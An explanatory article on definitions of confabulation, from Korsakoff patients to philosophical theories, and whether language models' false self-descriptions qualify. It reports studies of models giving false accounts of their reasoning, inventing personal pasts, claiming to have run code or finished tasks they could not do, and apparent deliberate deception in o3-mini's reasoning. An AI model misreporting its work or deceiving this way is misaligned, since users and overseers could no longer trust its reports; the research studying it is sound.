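# Definitions of confabulation and whether language models' false self-descriptions meet them

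## What confabulation is, and how language models misdescribe themselves

People confabulate when they sincerely give an account that lacks proper grounds and do not notice the lack. This definition is provisional because the term is disputed. Clinicians traditionally reserve it for false memories that a patient reports without intending to deceive, while many philosophers apply it to any ill-grounded claim that the speaker believes is sound. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent statements about how they reached an answer or what they would do in some situation. Many of these statements are false, and researchers have begun to describe the false ones as confabulations. Whether that description is right depends both on facts about the models and on which definition one accepts.

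The standard human example comes from memory clinics. The philosopher Hirstein, in *Introduction*, an overview of the subject, imagines someone asking a patient what he did yesterday. The man replies, "I was at the office, doing the year-end inventory," although he retired 20 years ago. The people who study such patients mostly agree that they are not lying, even though they have an obvious motive to lie, since a good story makes them look healthy.

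Confabulation need not involve memory. Some people whose brain damage has paralysed one side of the body deny the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. When a doctor asks why the arm is not moving, such a patient may answer, "My arthritis is bothering me." *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a historical review, describes patients who say they can climb stairs, or who claim to have made a movement they failed to make.

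In split-brain patients, the experimenter knows the real cause of the action, so the invented reason is easy to spot. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) recounts the best-known experiment on a split-brain patient. Researchers showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked out a picture of a shovel to go with the snow. But his left hemisphere, which had been shown only the claw, controlled his speech. When the experimenter asked about the shovel, he said it was simple: "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed." In another experiment, researchers gave a patient's right hemisphere an instruction to stand up. The patient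 stood and explained that he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

Healthy people seem to do something similar. In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by citing qualities of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and supply a plausible reason instead. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute this interpretation because shoppers who compared the pairs one after another may have chosen by apparent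 quality.

The stocking study was one of a series. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%, yet the students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave explanations like "My mother uses Tide." Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of these explanations may have identified a real cause, even one more important than the word pairs. Newer work also shows that people can get their own reasons largely right, at least in a controlled setting. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weight that people said they had given to each feature of an option with the weight that best fitted their actual choices, and found average correlations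 between 0.57 and 0.86 across its studies.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out to the explanations given by the split-brain patients and by Nisbett and Wilson's participants. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) more cautiously describes a "structural analog" of confabulation, meaning a plausible explanation with no connection to the actual cause. That comparison leaves out the patients' belief in what they say, and it is unclear what would count as belief in a language model.

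### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text, called its context, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the computation again, so a reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

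Developers train the model on a large amount of text, and it learns its own ways of solving problems. They do not write the rules for this computation by hand. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe two broad phases of training in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and arguments on web forums continue. A developer can already use this model as a crude assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's part. Post-training then adjusts the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this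 may include further training on curated conversations, rewards that reflect human ratings, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. The resulting system writes "I" fluently. Marks and colleagues regard this "I" as a character the model has learned to portray by drawing on the people and fictional figures in its training text, though they are unsure how complete that account is. A shorter version, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, compares discussing the Assistant's beliefs and goals to discussing Hamlet's.

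When a user asks the Assistant why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation is a further computation that starts from the answer already given and is not guaranteed to use whatever produced that answer. The model might reconstruct a likely story from the text alone, or it might draw on the real cause without mentioning it. A reader cannot tell these two cases apart from the transcript.

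An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how much a model's report of its own choice can depend on the visible text. The researchers gave a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply "DONE", which it did. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. But when the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. The model had not made a choice before it was asked, so any statement about which option it had picked described an event that never happened. When the researchers instead wrote into the context that the secret choice was number 8, the model put about 99.9% of its probability on number 8.

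### Errors about the world and errors about the model

Most public discussion of falsehoods from chatbots concerns hallucinations, which are errors about the world, such as a court ruling that no court issued or a book that nobody wrote. Some writers also call these confabulations. A self-description is anything a language model says about its own processing, behaviour, choices, knowledge or history, and it can be false even when everything the model says about the world is true. One sentence can contain both errors. If a chatbot with no access to legal databases writes "I checked the court's records and found this ruling", and the ruling does not exist, then the ruling is a hallucination and the claim to have checked is a false self-description. False self-descriptions resemble the errors of confabulating patients more closely than hallucinations do, since the patients are also mostly wrong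 about their own pasts, bodies and actions.

### Four kinds of false self-description

A language model can give a false account of how it reached an answer. For example, it might multiply two numbers correctly and then say that it multiplied the units, carried the three and did the tens, when its computation ran differently. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a real case in addition when they traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. TechSpot's report on the work used the example of 36 plus 59, which the model adds without following the schoolbook procedure. When asked how it got the answer, the model does not describe the method it used.

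A model's account of how it reached a judgment can admit fault and still be doubtful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to judge which text came from a teenager, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, often to confess that it had taken enthusiasm for sport, or a slip in grammar, as a sign of youth. The researchers treat these confessions as plausible text and doubt that they describe the process behind the judgment. Counting words cannot rule out that the stereotype caused the judgment, but a model could write the same confession whether or not it did.

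A model makes a false forecast of its own behaviour when it wrongly predicts what it would do. For example, it might write, "If you insisted that my correct answer was wrong, I would stand by it," and then give way at the first objection. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared forecasts with behaviour on nine evaluations, using twelve model set-ups from six laboratories. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each subject. Llama-3.3-70B forecast a rate of 0% for every subject. Across all nine evaluations, forecasts based on a plain description of the situation correlated with behaviour at +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing each model the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28, so the improvement did not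 come from special self-knowledge. The forecasts also erred in the models' favour, and the models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people. People who had only read a description of an experiment predicted the influence of its stimuli much as the participants reported it, which suggested that both groups were relying on common sense. Newell and Shanks point to later studies in which participants did have an advantage over observers. The evidence on models is also mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which several models predicted their own outputs somewhat well, and in which models trained for the task predicted themselves better than other models with similar training could predict them. The paper concludes that models have some privileged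 access to themselves, but expresses doubt that this involves awareness of their own processing.

Language models sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. A model that said "When I taught in Lyon, my students always stumbled over this verb" would be inventing a personal past. Marks and colleagues cite findings that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have made mistakes while copying a number off the screen by hand. A Claude model in charge of a vending machine business promised to deliver products to a customer in person and added that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues explain that the model draws on the human characters in its training text when it portrays the Assistant, and sometimes portrays the Assistant as literally human.

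The remaining kind is the accepted misattribution, in which a model defends a choice or statement it never made. For example, a model picks the second of two drafts, the user thanks it for picking the first, and the model replies, "Yes, I preferred the first because its opening is more direct." Psychologists call the human version choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and then, on some trials, showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They failed to detect 91% of the swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. Wu then told fifteen language models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false attribution in 4.1% to 33% of trials.

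Unlike people, a model can consult its earlier answer here, because the answer is still in the context. This seems to matter for some models. When Wu had models state their first choice without giving reasons, the share of misattributions that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly all misattributions with or without reasons. Politeness may also lead models to accept misattributions, because under open pressure most models gave up choices that Wu had correctly attributed to them.

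Tampering with single words can produce the same effect. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced every "the" in a model's own answer with an unrelated word. When "rowboat" appeared partway through Qwen2.5-72B's answer about how many days there are in a week, the model apologised for the mistake and explained what it had meant to say.

### Why the label matters

Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* describes Mr A, a 73-year-old nursing home resident who told stories about the staff, including that they were sleeping with him. No evidence supported the stories, and the aides thought he was making trouble deliberately and called him "a liar and a troublemaker". Two years earlier he had been a well-liked businessman. Then an aneurysm burst in his anterior communicating artery, his memory was damaged, and he began telling the stories. Doctors particularly associate this injury with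 confabulation.

Someone who suspects a lie looks for a motive, and may reasonably blame the speaker or press for the truth. Pressing a confabulator achieves little, because they are not hiding the truth, and it can make matters worse. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) gives the example of Henry, a man with brain damage who has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When asked how he can already have four children, he answers that they are adopted, which is also false. Checking his story against the family's records would do more good than questioning him further. A person who is guessing is easier to deal with, since one can ask how sure they are. A speedometer that shows 40 in a parked car needs repair, and the question of sincerity does not arise.

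Anyone who reads a false report from a language model has to make the same choice, usually with less evidence. Models sometimes claim to have completed tasks they can't do. In a post about OpenAI's model o3-mini, Halstead and Westover note that it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a bias towards pleasing the user, or deliberate deception. They often found what they took to be intentional deception in o3-mini's written reasoning. If they are right about a given case, the model's developers have reason to look for whatever in training rewarded the deceit. If the model was confabulating, searching for intent is pointless, and asking the model whether it really ran the code may only produce a more detailed story, so the user would do better to check the log.

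## Clinical definitions: false memories told without intent to deceive

In 1889 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described amnesic patients who reported things that had never happened, and Psychiatric Times credits him with the first account of confabulation. Korsakoff's syndrome results from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. In the early 1900s the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke adopted *Konfabulationen* as a technical term for the false memories of such patients. When asked what they had done the day before, the patients did not remember but described events that had never happened or had happened long ago. The Latin root means to talk or converse, though Hirstein thinks the neurologists probably meant that their patients were making up fables.

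The traditional definition that grew out of this work is that a confabulation is a false report about a memory. Most clinicians add that the patient does not mean to deceive anyone. In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch (1995) called such reports "honest lying", a phrase that StatPearls, a medical reference work, still uses.

Clinicians have never fully agreed on how to define confabulation. Psychiatric Times also lists an older definition, an extreme form of lying, which is close to the opposite of Moscovitch's view, and a more recent one that covers actions as well as statements. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) notes that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not explicitly define the term. The manual says only that confabulating patients often recite imaginary events to fill gaps in their memory.

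### Henry's marriage

Henry, the man who said he had been married for four months, is patient HW in Moscovitch's chapter. He was 61 and had suffered a bleed on the surface of his brain. After surgeons clipped the blood vessel, large parts of both frontal lobes lost their blood supply and died. The inner parts of his temporal lobes, which the brain needs to store new memories, were undamaged.

In a 1987 interview, Henry laughed at having four children so soon after the wedding: "Not bad for 4 months!" He said the eldest was 32 and the youngest 22, which was close to the truth. He explained that he and his wife Martha had adopted them, and agreed that this was a little strange. But when the interviewer told him that his record showed a marriage of over 30 years, he did not find that any more reasonable. He answered further questions with more false claims, saying that this was his second marriage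 and that the first, two years earlier, had ended in divorce. When the interviewer established that he was Catholic and suggested that this would have made things difficult, Henry agreed and explained that the first marriage had been invalid.

Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation, because it was Henry's honest answer to a question. The adoptions were secondary confabulations, which Henry produced to reconcile that answer with his knowledge that he had four grown children. This difference counts against one of the oldest theories of confabulation, Bonhoeffer's idea that some patients confabulate out of embarrassment, to cover a lapse of memory. Embarrassment might explain the adoptions, but it can't explain the four months, because that answer made the adoptions necessary. Henry also wasn't trying to please his interviewer, because he kept to his story when the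 interviewer suggested a better one. Such patients don't fill every gap either, and according to Moscovitch, their most common error is to give no answer or a very thin one.

Moscovitch attributes these patients' confabulations to trouble searching their memories. Some memories come to mind automatically when something prompts them. Others need a deliberate search, followed by a check that what comes up makes sense. For example, someone might work out where they were last March by recalling which job they had then. If the search is faulty, the wrong material comes up, and if the check is faulty too, the patient says it. The material usually comes from the patient's real life. Henry once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman because they had been discussing a friend of Henry's who sold insurance. In other interviews Henry could describe his wedding in some detail, so he had not lost the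 memory of it.

This makes Henry an awkward case for one recent attempt to apply the term to language models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as a confabulation if no change made while running the model corrects it, and compares this to a person who lacks the relevant memory. A wrong answer about an event that took place after the model's training data ends would be an example. If the model has the information and still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". The distinction is useful to an engineer because rewording the question can help only if the model has the information. But Henry had the information and could not reliably retrieve it, so this test would classify one of the standard examples of confabulation as a semantic illusion.

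Users can easily elicit secondary confabulations from a language model. If a chatbot has said that it used to teach in Lyon and the user asks which school, it will probably name one, because its reply has to fit the conversation so far. If the user then asks for the head teacher, it will probably name one too. Ten such false statements may all stem from one error, in which case counting the false statements in a transcript would exaggerate how often the model went wrong.

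### Objections to the traditional definition

Hirstein objects to each of the three parts, beginning with falsity. Suppose a Korsakoff's patient, when asked what day it is, correctly says Tuesday. His previous four answers were wrong, and there is good reason to think he confabulates in general, so it would be odd to say he had stopped confabulating for one answer. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who, with little or no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer. He did have it, but no doctor detected it. Both men are right by luck, and philosophers call such cases veridical confabulation.

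In *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, Michaelian (2018) compares confabulations that happen to be true to hallucinations that happen to match reality, such as hallucinating a clock on a wall where there is a clock. Michaelian accepts that a definition based on falsity may be good enough for most clinical purposes, since most confabulations are false, but rejects it as an account of what confabulation is. The same reasoning applies to language models. If a chatbot always says that it double-checked its answer, whether or not it did, its claim is no better founded when it happens to be true, so counting only the false claims misses part of the problem.

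Hirstein's second objection is that confabulation does not have to be verbal. One research group temporarily disabled one hemisphere of each patient's brain, let the patient feel a fabric with one hand, and asked them to point to the matching sample with the other. The researchers described some of the pointing as confabulation. Others applied the word to patients who added features to a drawing when they reproduced it from memory. Moscovitch also includes actions. Two of his patients thought the hospital was their workplace. One treated the nurses as office staff, and the other kept trying to leave for home in the evening.

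The memory requirement is the most restrictive part. Hirstein says that even patients with Korsakoff's syndrome make up many of their claims on the spot, and that nobody can trace them to any actual memory. By the middle of the century, doctors were also using the word for patients whose problem was not memory. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind wrote of a patient who gave "confabulatory responses" in an eye test when there was nothing to see. Doctors and researchers later extended the term to people who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and to split-brain patients. A strict memory requirement would exclude all of these people.

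Requiring confabulations to be false memories would also rule out many of the false self-descriptions that language models produce. An invented personal past has the form of a memory, and so does a model's defence of a choice it never made. A false account of how the model produced an answer is harder to classify, because the process finished moments ago and the model may never have recorded it in a form it could recall. A model's false prediction of its own behaviour is about the future, so it can't be a false memory.

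Dropping the memory requirement from "honest lying" makes the definition too broad, because any false claim made without intent to deceive then counts as confabulation. Hirstein points out that jokes, irony and storytelling would need special exceptions. The larger problem is that the definition would cover every honest mistake. A traveller who reads a misprinted timetable and tells a friend the wrong departure time is not confabulating. Even with the memory requirement restored, the definition would still cover ordinary memory errors, such as parking on level two and sincerely remembering level three.

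Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, fairly objects that "hallucination" wrongly suggests a fault of perception, and argues that doctors should call language models' errors confabulations instead. But a chatbot that repeats a mistake common in its training text is in much the same position as the traveller with the misprinted timetable, and calling its error a confabulation says little more than that it was wrong unintentionally. A more informative definition has to identify what was wrong with Henry but not with the traveller. Hirstein answers that confabulators have bad grounds for their claim and should notice this but don't, while philosophers of memory have looked for the answer in how the false memory arises.

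### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Clinicians also classify confabulations by how they arise. Schnider (2003) describes an older division between momentary confabulations, which patients produce to avoid embarrassment, and fantastic ones. In 1987 Michael Kopelman studied patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease and distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which are confident, elaborate and internally coherent, from provoked ones, which are shorter wrong answers to direct questions. Provoked confabulation does not require brain damage. Hirstein mentions experiments in which researchers got false memories from healthy people by pressing them to say something after they had admitted they did not remember.

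Kopelman's contrast is separate from Moscovitch's. Henry's claim about his marriage was primary, because he wasn't using it to explain anything else, but he made it in reply to a question. Bernecker reports a finer classification by Schnider, which has four forms: small distortions in memory tests, plausible remarks in conversation, fantastic stories with no basis in reality, and the most serious form, in which patients are disoriented and act on what they say.

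*The Character of Confabulation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turns Kopelman's description into three measurements on a language model. The first, a proxy for confident delivery, is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it, so low entropy counts as confidence. The second, an elaboration ratio, is a proxy for how much story the model builds around its answer. The third, a proxy for failed self-monitoring, is the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence.

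The researchers applied these measurements to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They sorted the answers into six categories and compared the result with 50 answers they had labelled by hand. The agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers turned off the model's written reasoning, it refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its responses were confabulations. The researchers classed 29% of all responses as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones.

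If refusals, correct answers and confabulations are separate categories, at most 28% of the answers could have been confabulations when reasoning was off. Turning reasoning on raised confabulation by at least 38 percentage points and correct answers by 14. Hirstein describes a similar contrast in patients. Those with damage only towards the back of the memory system freely admit that they cannot remember, while those who also have frontal damage tend to answer anyway. The model moved from the first pattern to the second when the only change was that it wrote out some reasoning first.

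The labels "spontaneous" and "provoked" fit this experiment less well. Every answer responded to a direct question, so all of them were provoked in the plain sense of the word. The study separates a confident, elaborate style from a brief one, which is only part of Kopelman's contrast. The questions were also about the world, so the results may not carry over to what a model says about itself. Among false self-descriptions, the Claude model's promise to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer, looks closer to a spontaneous confabulation, assuming no customer had asked what it was wearing.

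### What separates confabulating from remembering

Mnemonic confabulation is seeming to remember an event when the seeming memory lacks a proper basis in one's past. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a proper basis. Sarah Robins holds a causal theory, which Baysan (2018) summarises in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*. On this theory, a person remembers an event if the event happened, the person's representation of it matches what happened, and there is an appropriate causal connection between the two. Robins says the person is confabulating when none of these conditions holds.

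The theory allows for an error between remembering and confabulating, which Robins calls misremembering. In a well-known experiment, people study a list of related words such as "hospital", "sick" and "nurse", and later recall seeing "doctor", which was not on the list. Their memory is wrong, but they could not have made this particular mistake unless they had kept something from the list. This connection to the event distinguishes misremembering from confabulation, which has no such connection.

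Causal theorists usually require the causal chain from an experience to a later memory to run through a memory trace, something the experience left in the person's own mind or brain. To show why, Michaelian retells a case from the philosophers Martin and Deutscher, who introduced the modern causal theory in 1966. A man has an accident and tells a friend about it. A second accident then wipes out all his memory of the first. The friend tells him what happened, he forgets the conversation, and in the end he seems to remember the first accident. His story is true and the accident did cause it, but only through the friend, so he has relearned the story rather than remembered the event.

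Bernecker defends a version of the causal theory that allows for veridical confabulation, in which the seeming memory is true. On this view, a person confabulates when their seeming memory does not depend in the right way on how they represented the event at the time. The test is whether they would seem to remember the same thing if the past had been different. A hypochondriac who did have thyroid cancer is still confabulating if he would seem to remember it whether or not he had ever had it. By contrast, someone who remembers their wedding would remember it differently if it had gone differently.

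Michaelian thinks the causal connection is unnecessary. On the simulation theory, the mind has one system for constructing events, and people use it to picture next week's dinner as well as last week's. Remembering is imagining the past through a reliable process, one that tends to produce accurate results. The process usually draws on information the person kept from the event, but it does not have to. Misremembering is an occasional failure of a reliable process, and confabulation is what an unreliable process produces, whether true or false.

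The two theories classify some ordinary memories differently. People who have looked at a photograph often remember seeing slightly more of the scene than it showed, an effect called boundary extension. The extra strip is usually accurate, because the scene really did continue that way. As Michaelian reconstructs the argument, Bernecker treats this as confabulation because the person never saw the extra strip, and concludes that a reliable process can produce confabulations. Michaelian replies that healthy people do this all the time, so the word "confabulation" would no longer be useful if it covered such cases. The reply is convincing for boundary extension, but it doesn't show that causal connections are irrelevant to the difference between Henry's memories and other people's. *Two Informational Theories of Memory* tests both theories on further cases and proposes repairs to each. These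 cases include the "lost in the mall" experiments, in which researchers led people to remember a childhood event that never happened.

Michaelian raises another difficulty for the causal theory. Someone who daydreams about winning a race has no causal connection to a past victory, and neither does someone who confabulates one. Even if the missing connection distinguishes both from someone who remembers winning, it can't explain how confabulating differs from daydreaming.

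Baysan raises a different objection to Robins, arguing that a mental state can fail all three of Robins's conditions without being a confabulation. For it to be one, something must also have gone wrong with the person or their memory system. Suppose a neurosurgeon could implant a vivid memory of a trip to Venice in a healthy person who had never been there. No past event matches the memory or caused it in the right way, but the person's memory may be working exactly as it should with the material the surgeon put there, and it seems harsh to group them with Henry.

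In the same 2018 paper, Michaelian accepts some of the causal theorists' criticisms and adds a second level to the simulation theory, in which people monitor the memories they produce and may reject one that seems doubtful. Michaelian takes from Schnider the case of Mrs B, who described events that had not taken place, recognised people she did not know, and believed she had obligations she no longer had. Her memory produced false material and her monitoring failed to reject it. Michaelian calls people with both faults full confabulators. A partial confabulator has the same faulty memory but good monitoring, and so rejects most of the bad memories. There could also be people with sound memories and faulty monitoring, who would reject things they had remembered correctly. The theory resembles Hirstein's two-factor theory, except that Michaelian does not require faulty monitoring, so partial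 confabulators still confabulate even though they seldom believe the result.

### Language models with invented childhoods

Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured how often a language model invents a personal past. The first attempt found almost no invented pasts, but it used conversations in which users relied on the model for support, which gave it little reason to talk about itself. Chen then used material in which a user described a real experience and invited the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model made up a past on about 40% of these turns, including pets, a recent breakup, and a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

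When Chen simply instructed the model to act as an assistant, the rate of inventions was 22%, so the model was not merely playing a role Chen had assigned, although the original prompt seems to have encouraged the inventions. Telling the model that it had no past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%. An unrelated rule of the same kind did not have this effect, so the content of the instruction mattered. Chen also compared the model's written reasoning with its replies. Inventions appeared at nearly the same rate in both, 39% and 36%, so the model was not visibly planning a lie in its reasoning and then telling it in the reply. The conversations did not involve real users, and the rate could be much lower with people who were not deliberately inviting such stories.

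In Kopelman's terms, these are provoked confabulations. They are elaborate, like spontaneous ones, but nearly disappear when nobody elicits them. Chen calls the behaviour both "self-confabulation" and a deception, which is hard to reconcile with clinical usage, where people who confabulate do not mean to deceive.

The invented childhood fails every condition on Robins's account. There was no childhood, so no events from it could match the story or have caused it. The story does have causes in the past, because the model learned to write about childhoods from memoirs and forum posts, but the experiences they describe belonged to other people. If the man in Martin and Deutscher's case does not remember his own accident when his knowledge of it came through a friend, then training on a stranger's memoir does not make a model remember the stranger's childhood.

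Michaelian's account leads to the same verdict, though less neatly. The process that wrote the story is completely unreliable about the model's personal past, because the model has none. It may be fairly reliable about what human childhoods are like, which would explain why the stories are plausible. The process counts as confabulating, rather than just imagining, if the model offers the story as a memory. A novelist who writes in the first person isn't confabulating, and neither is a chatbot that a user has asked to play a retired teacher. The 22% rate under a plain prompt is therefore better evidence of confabulation than the 39% rate, because the plain prompt didn't ask for a character.

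Baysan's condition is the hardest to apply because it requires a failure of the subject or of the subject's memory system. A chatbot with no stored records has no system for storing memories of a childhood, so no such system can malfunction. One could say instead that the failure lies in claiming a past at all, and Chen's instruction gives this some support. Henry's interviewer told him that his record showed a 30-year marriage, which did not help, but one sentence in the instructions almost completely stopped the model from claiming a past. Chen's results fit two explanations. The sentence may have prompted a check that the model could have made all along, which would resemble the monitoring of a partial confabulator, or it may have changed what kind of speaker the model was portraying, without any checking.

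A chatbot like this had no childhood, so any childhood it describes can be confabulated but not misremembered. Misremembering requires keeping something from an event and getting the details wrong. A model can come close to that when it describes its own conversation. Suppose it recommended the second of two drafts and later says that it recommended the first, but correctly repeats the reason it gave at the time. The transcript is still in the model's context, so the natural explanation is that it drew on the transcript and made a mistake.

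### Agents that store false memories

Some language models work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, and some of these agents store notes for later use. Such an agent has something like a personal past, such as a kitchen it searched yesterday or a test it ran that failed, and there may be a record of these events. If the record lists three searched drawers and the agent later reports searching four, it has kept information from a real event and distorted it.

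A causal theorist could object that reading a note is not remembering. A person who has forgotten a holiday and learns about it from an old diary has relearned it. But the comparison is inexact, because the person also has a memory that the diary replaces. For many agents, the notes are the only thing that carries information from one attempt to the next, and they serve the function that a memory trace serves in a person. Whether that makes them memory depends partly on how strictly one defines "trace", a term Bernecker and Michaelian both discuss with humans in mind.

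In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied what happens when the notes are false. They examined Reflexion, a design in which an agent that fails at a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong, then reads its stored reflections before the next attempt. They used existing logs from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent receives written tasks such as putting a cool mug in the coffee machine. The agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, already an old model by 2026. It had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks, and on 50 of them it failed at least once and wrote a reflection.

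To find memories that had stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues computed a repetition rate for each task, the share of reflections after the first that are nearly identical to an earlier one. They called a memory frozen if the rate was at least 0.5, and 16 of the 50 memories were frozen. The tasks with frozen memories took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the correct object. In the task with the mug and the coffee machine, the agent wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though it was shown the correct task at the start of every attempt.

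Dixit and colleagues class a reflection as confabulated if it does not mention the right object. This test is easy to apply but imprecise. A reflection consisting only of "I should have looked in the drawers first" would count as confabulated but might be true. A reflection can also mention the right object but be wrong about why the attempt failed, as the researchers acknowledge. The tomato reflections are a clearer case of confabulation than the total of 121, because they describe a task that the agent did not have.

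The agent also acted on its false notes, much as one of Moscovitch's patients kept trying to leave the hospital to go home. This makes the case closer to Schnider's most serious form of confabulation than that of a chatbot that only makes false statements.

The causal and simulation theories disagree about where the agent went wrong. On the tenth attempt at the mug task, the agent reads its notes about the tomato and acts on them. If the notes had been about a mug, it would presumably have gone on with the mug, so its present account depends on what it stored, as Bernecker requires. Bernecker would not call this remembering, because he holds that a memory cannot inherit a mistake from what went into it. But the link to a stored record, which is missing in confabulation, is present here. If the agent confabulated, it did so when it wrote the first false reflection, and afterwards it accurately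 retrieved that false record.

Michaelian's account considers the whole cycle of writing and rereading, which was clearly unreliable in this task. The agent's monitoring also failed, since it had the correct task available each time and did not reject the notes. The agent therefore appears to be a full confabulator. But reliability depends on which cases one counts. In 34 of the 50 tasks where the agent wrote reflections, its memory did not freeze, and it usually succeeded quickly. Someone who counts all 50 tasks might call the process fairly reliable and the tomato case an unlucky exception, which Michaelian would call misremembering.

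Dixit and colleagues also tested whether the false memories caused the failures. They ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with false memories. Both involved examining an object under a lamp. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so removing the false memories was not enough to solve those tasks. The evidence that false memories hurt the agent's performance therefore comes from only two tasks.

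The researchers then used a simple program to show the model the task and its failed actions before it wrote each reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, including one it had failed without reflections. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but it still solved only two tasks and often repeated itself. In one task it copied the numbered lists from its reflections into its actions, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens" at every step.

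## Epistemic definitions: ill-grounded claims that the speaker takes to be sound

On epistemic definitions, which concern knowledge and evidence, a confabulator makes an ill-grounded claim and takes it to be sound. A claim is ill-grounded if it does not rest on evidence or a process that bears properly on its truth. The lack of good grounds separates confabulation from an honest mistake. A traveller who repeats a wrong departure time from a misprinted timetable has good grounds for the claim, because timetables are usually right. Henry had no comparable grounds for his claim that he had been married for four months.

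Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, give several reasons for defining confabulation this way. People with and without an illness confabulate, the impairments that lead to confabulation probably involve different parts of the brain, and no single theory explains how it arises. A definition based on the claims themselves does not have to settle these matters.

### Hirstein's six conditions

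The best-known epistemic definition comes from Hirstein. If p stands for any statement, a person confabulates that p if and only if:

1. they claim that p;
2. they believe that p;
3. their thought that p is ill-grounded;
4. they do not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. they should know that it is;
6. they are confident that p.

The first condition covers drawing and pointing as well as speech. The second excludes liars, and there is some evidence that confabulating patients meet it. *Self-Deception and Confabulation* (Hirstein 2000) describes an experiment with people who were paralysed on the left side and denied it. They could earn $10 by tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 by screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. They all chose the shoe and failed. Patients with the same paralysis who knew about it chose the bulb. Anyone who was only pretending to have a working arm also had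 a reason to choose the bulb.

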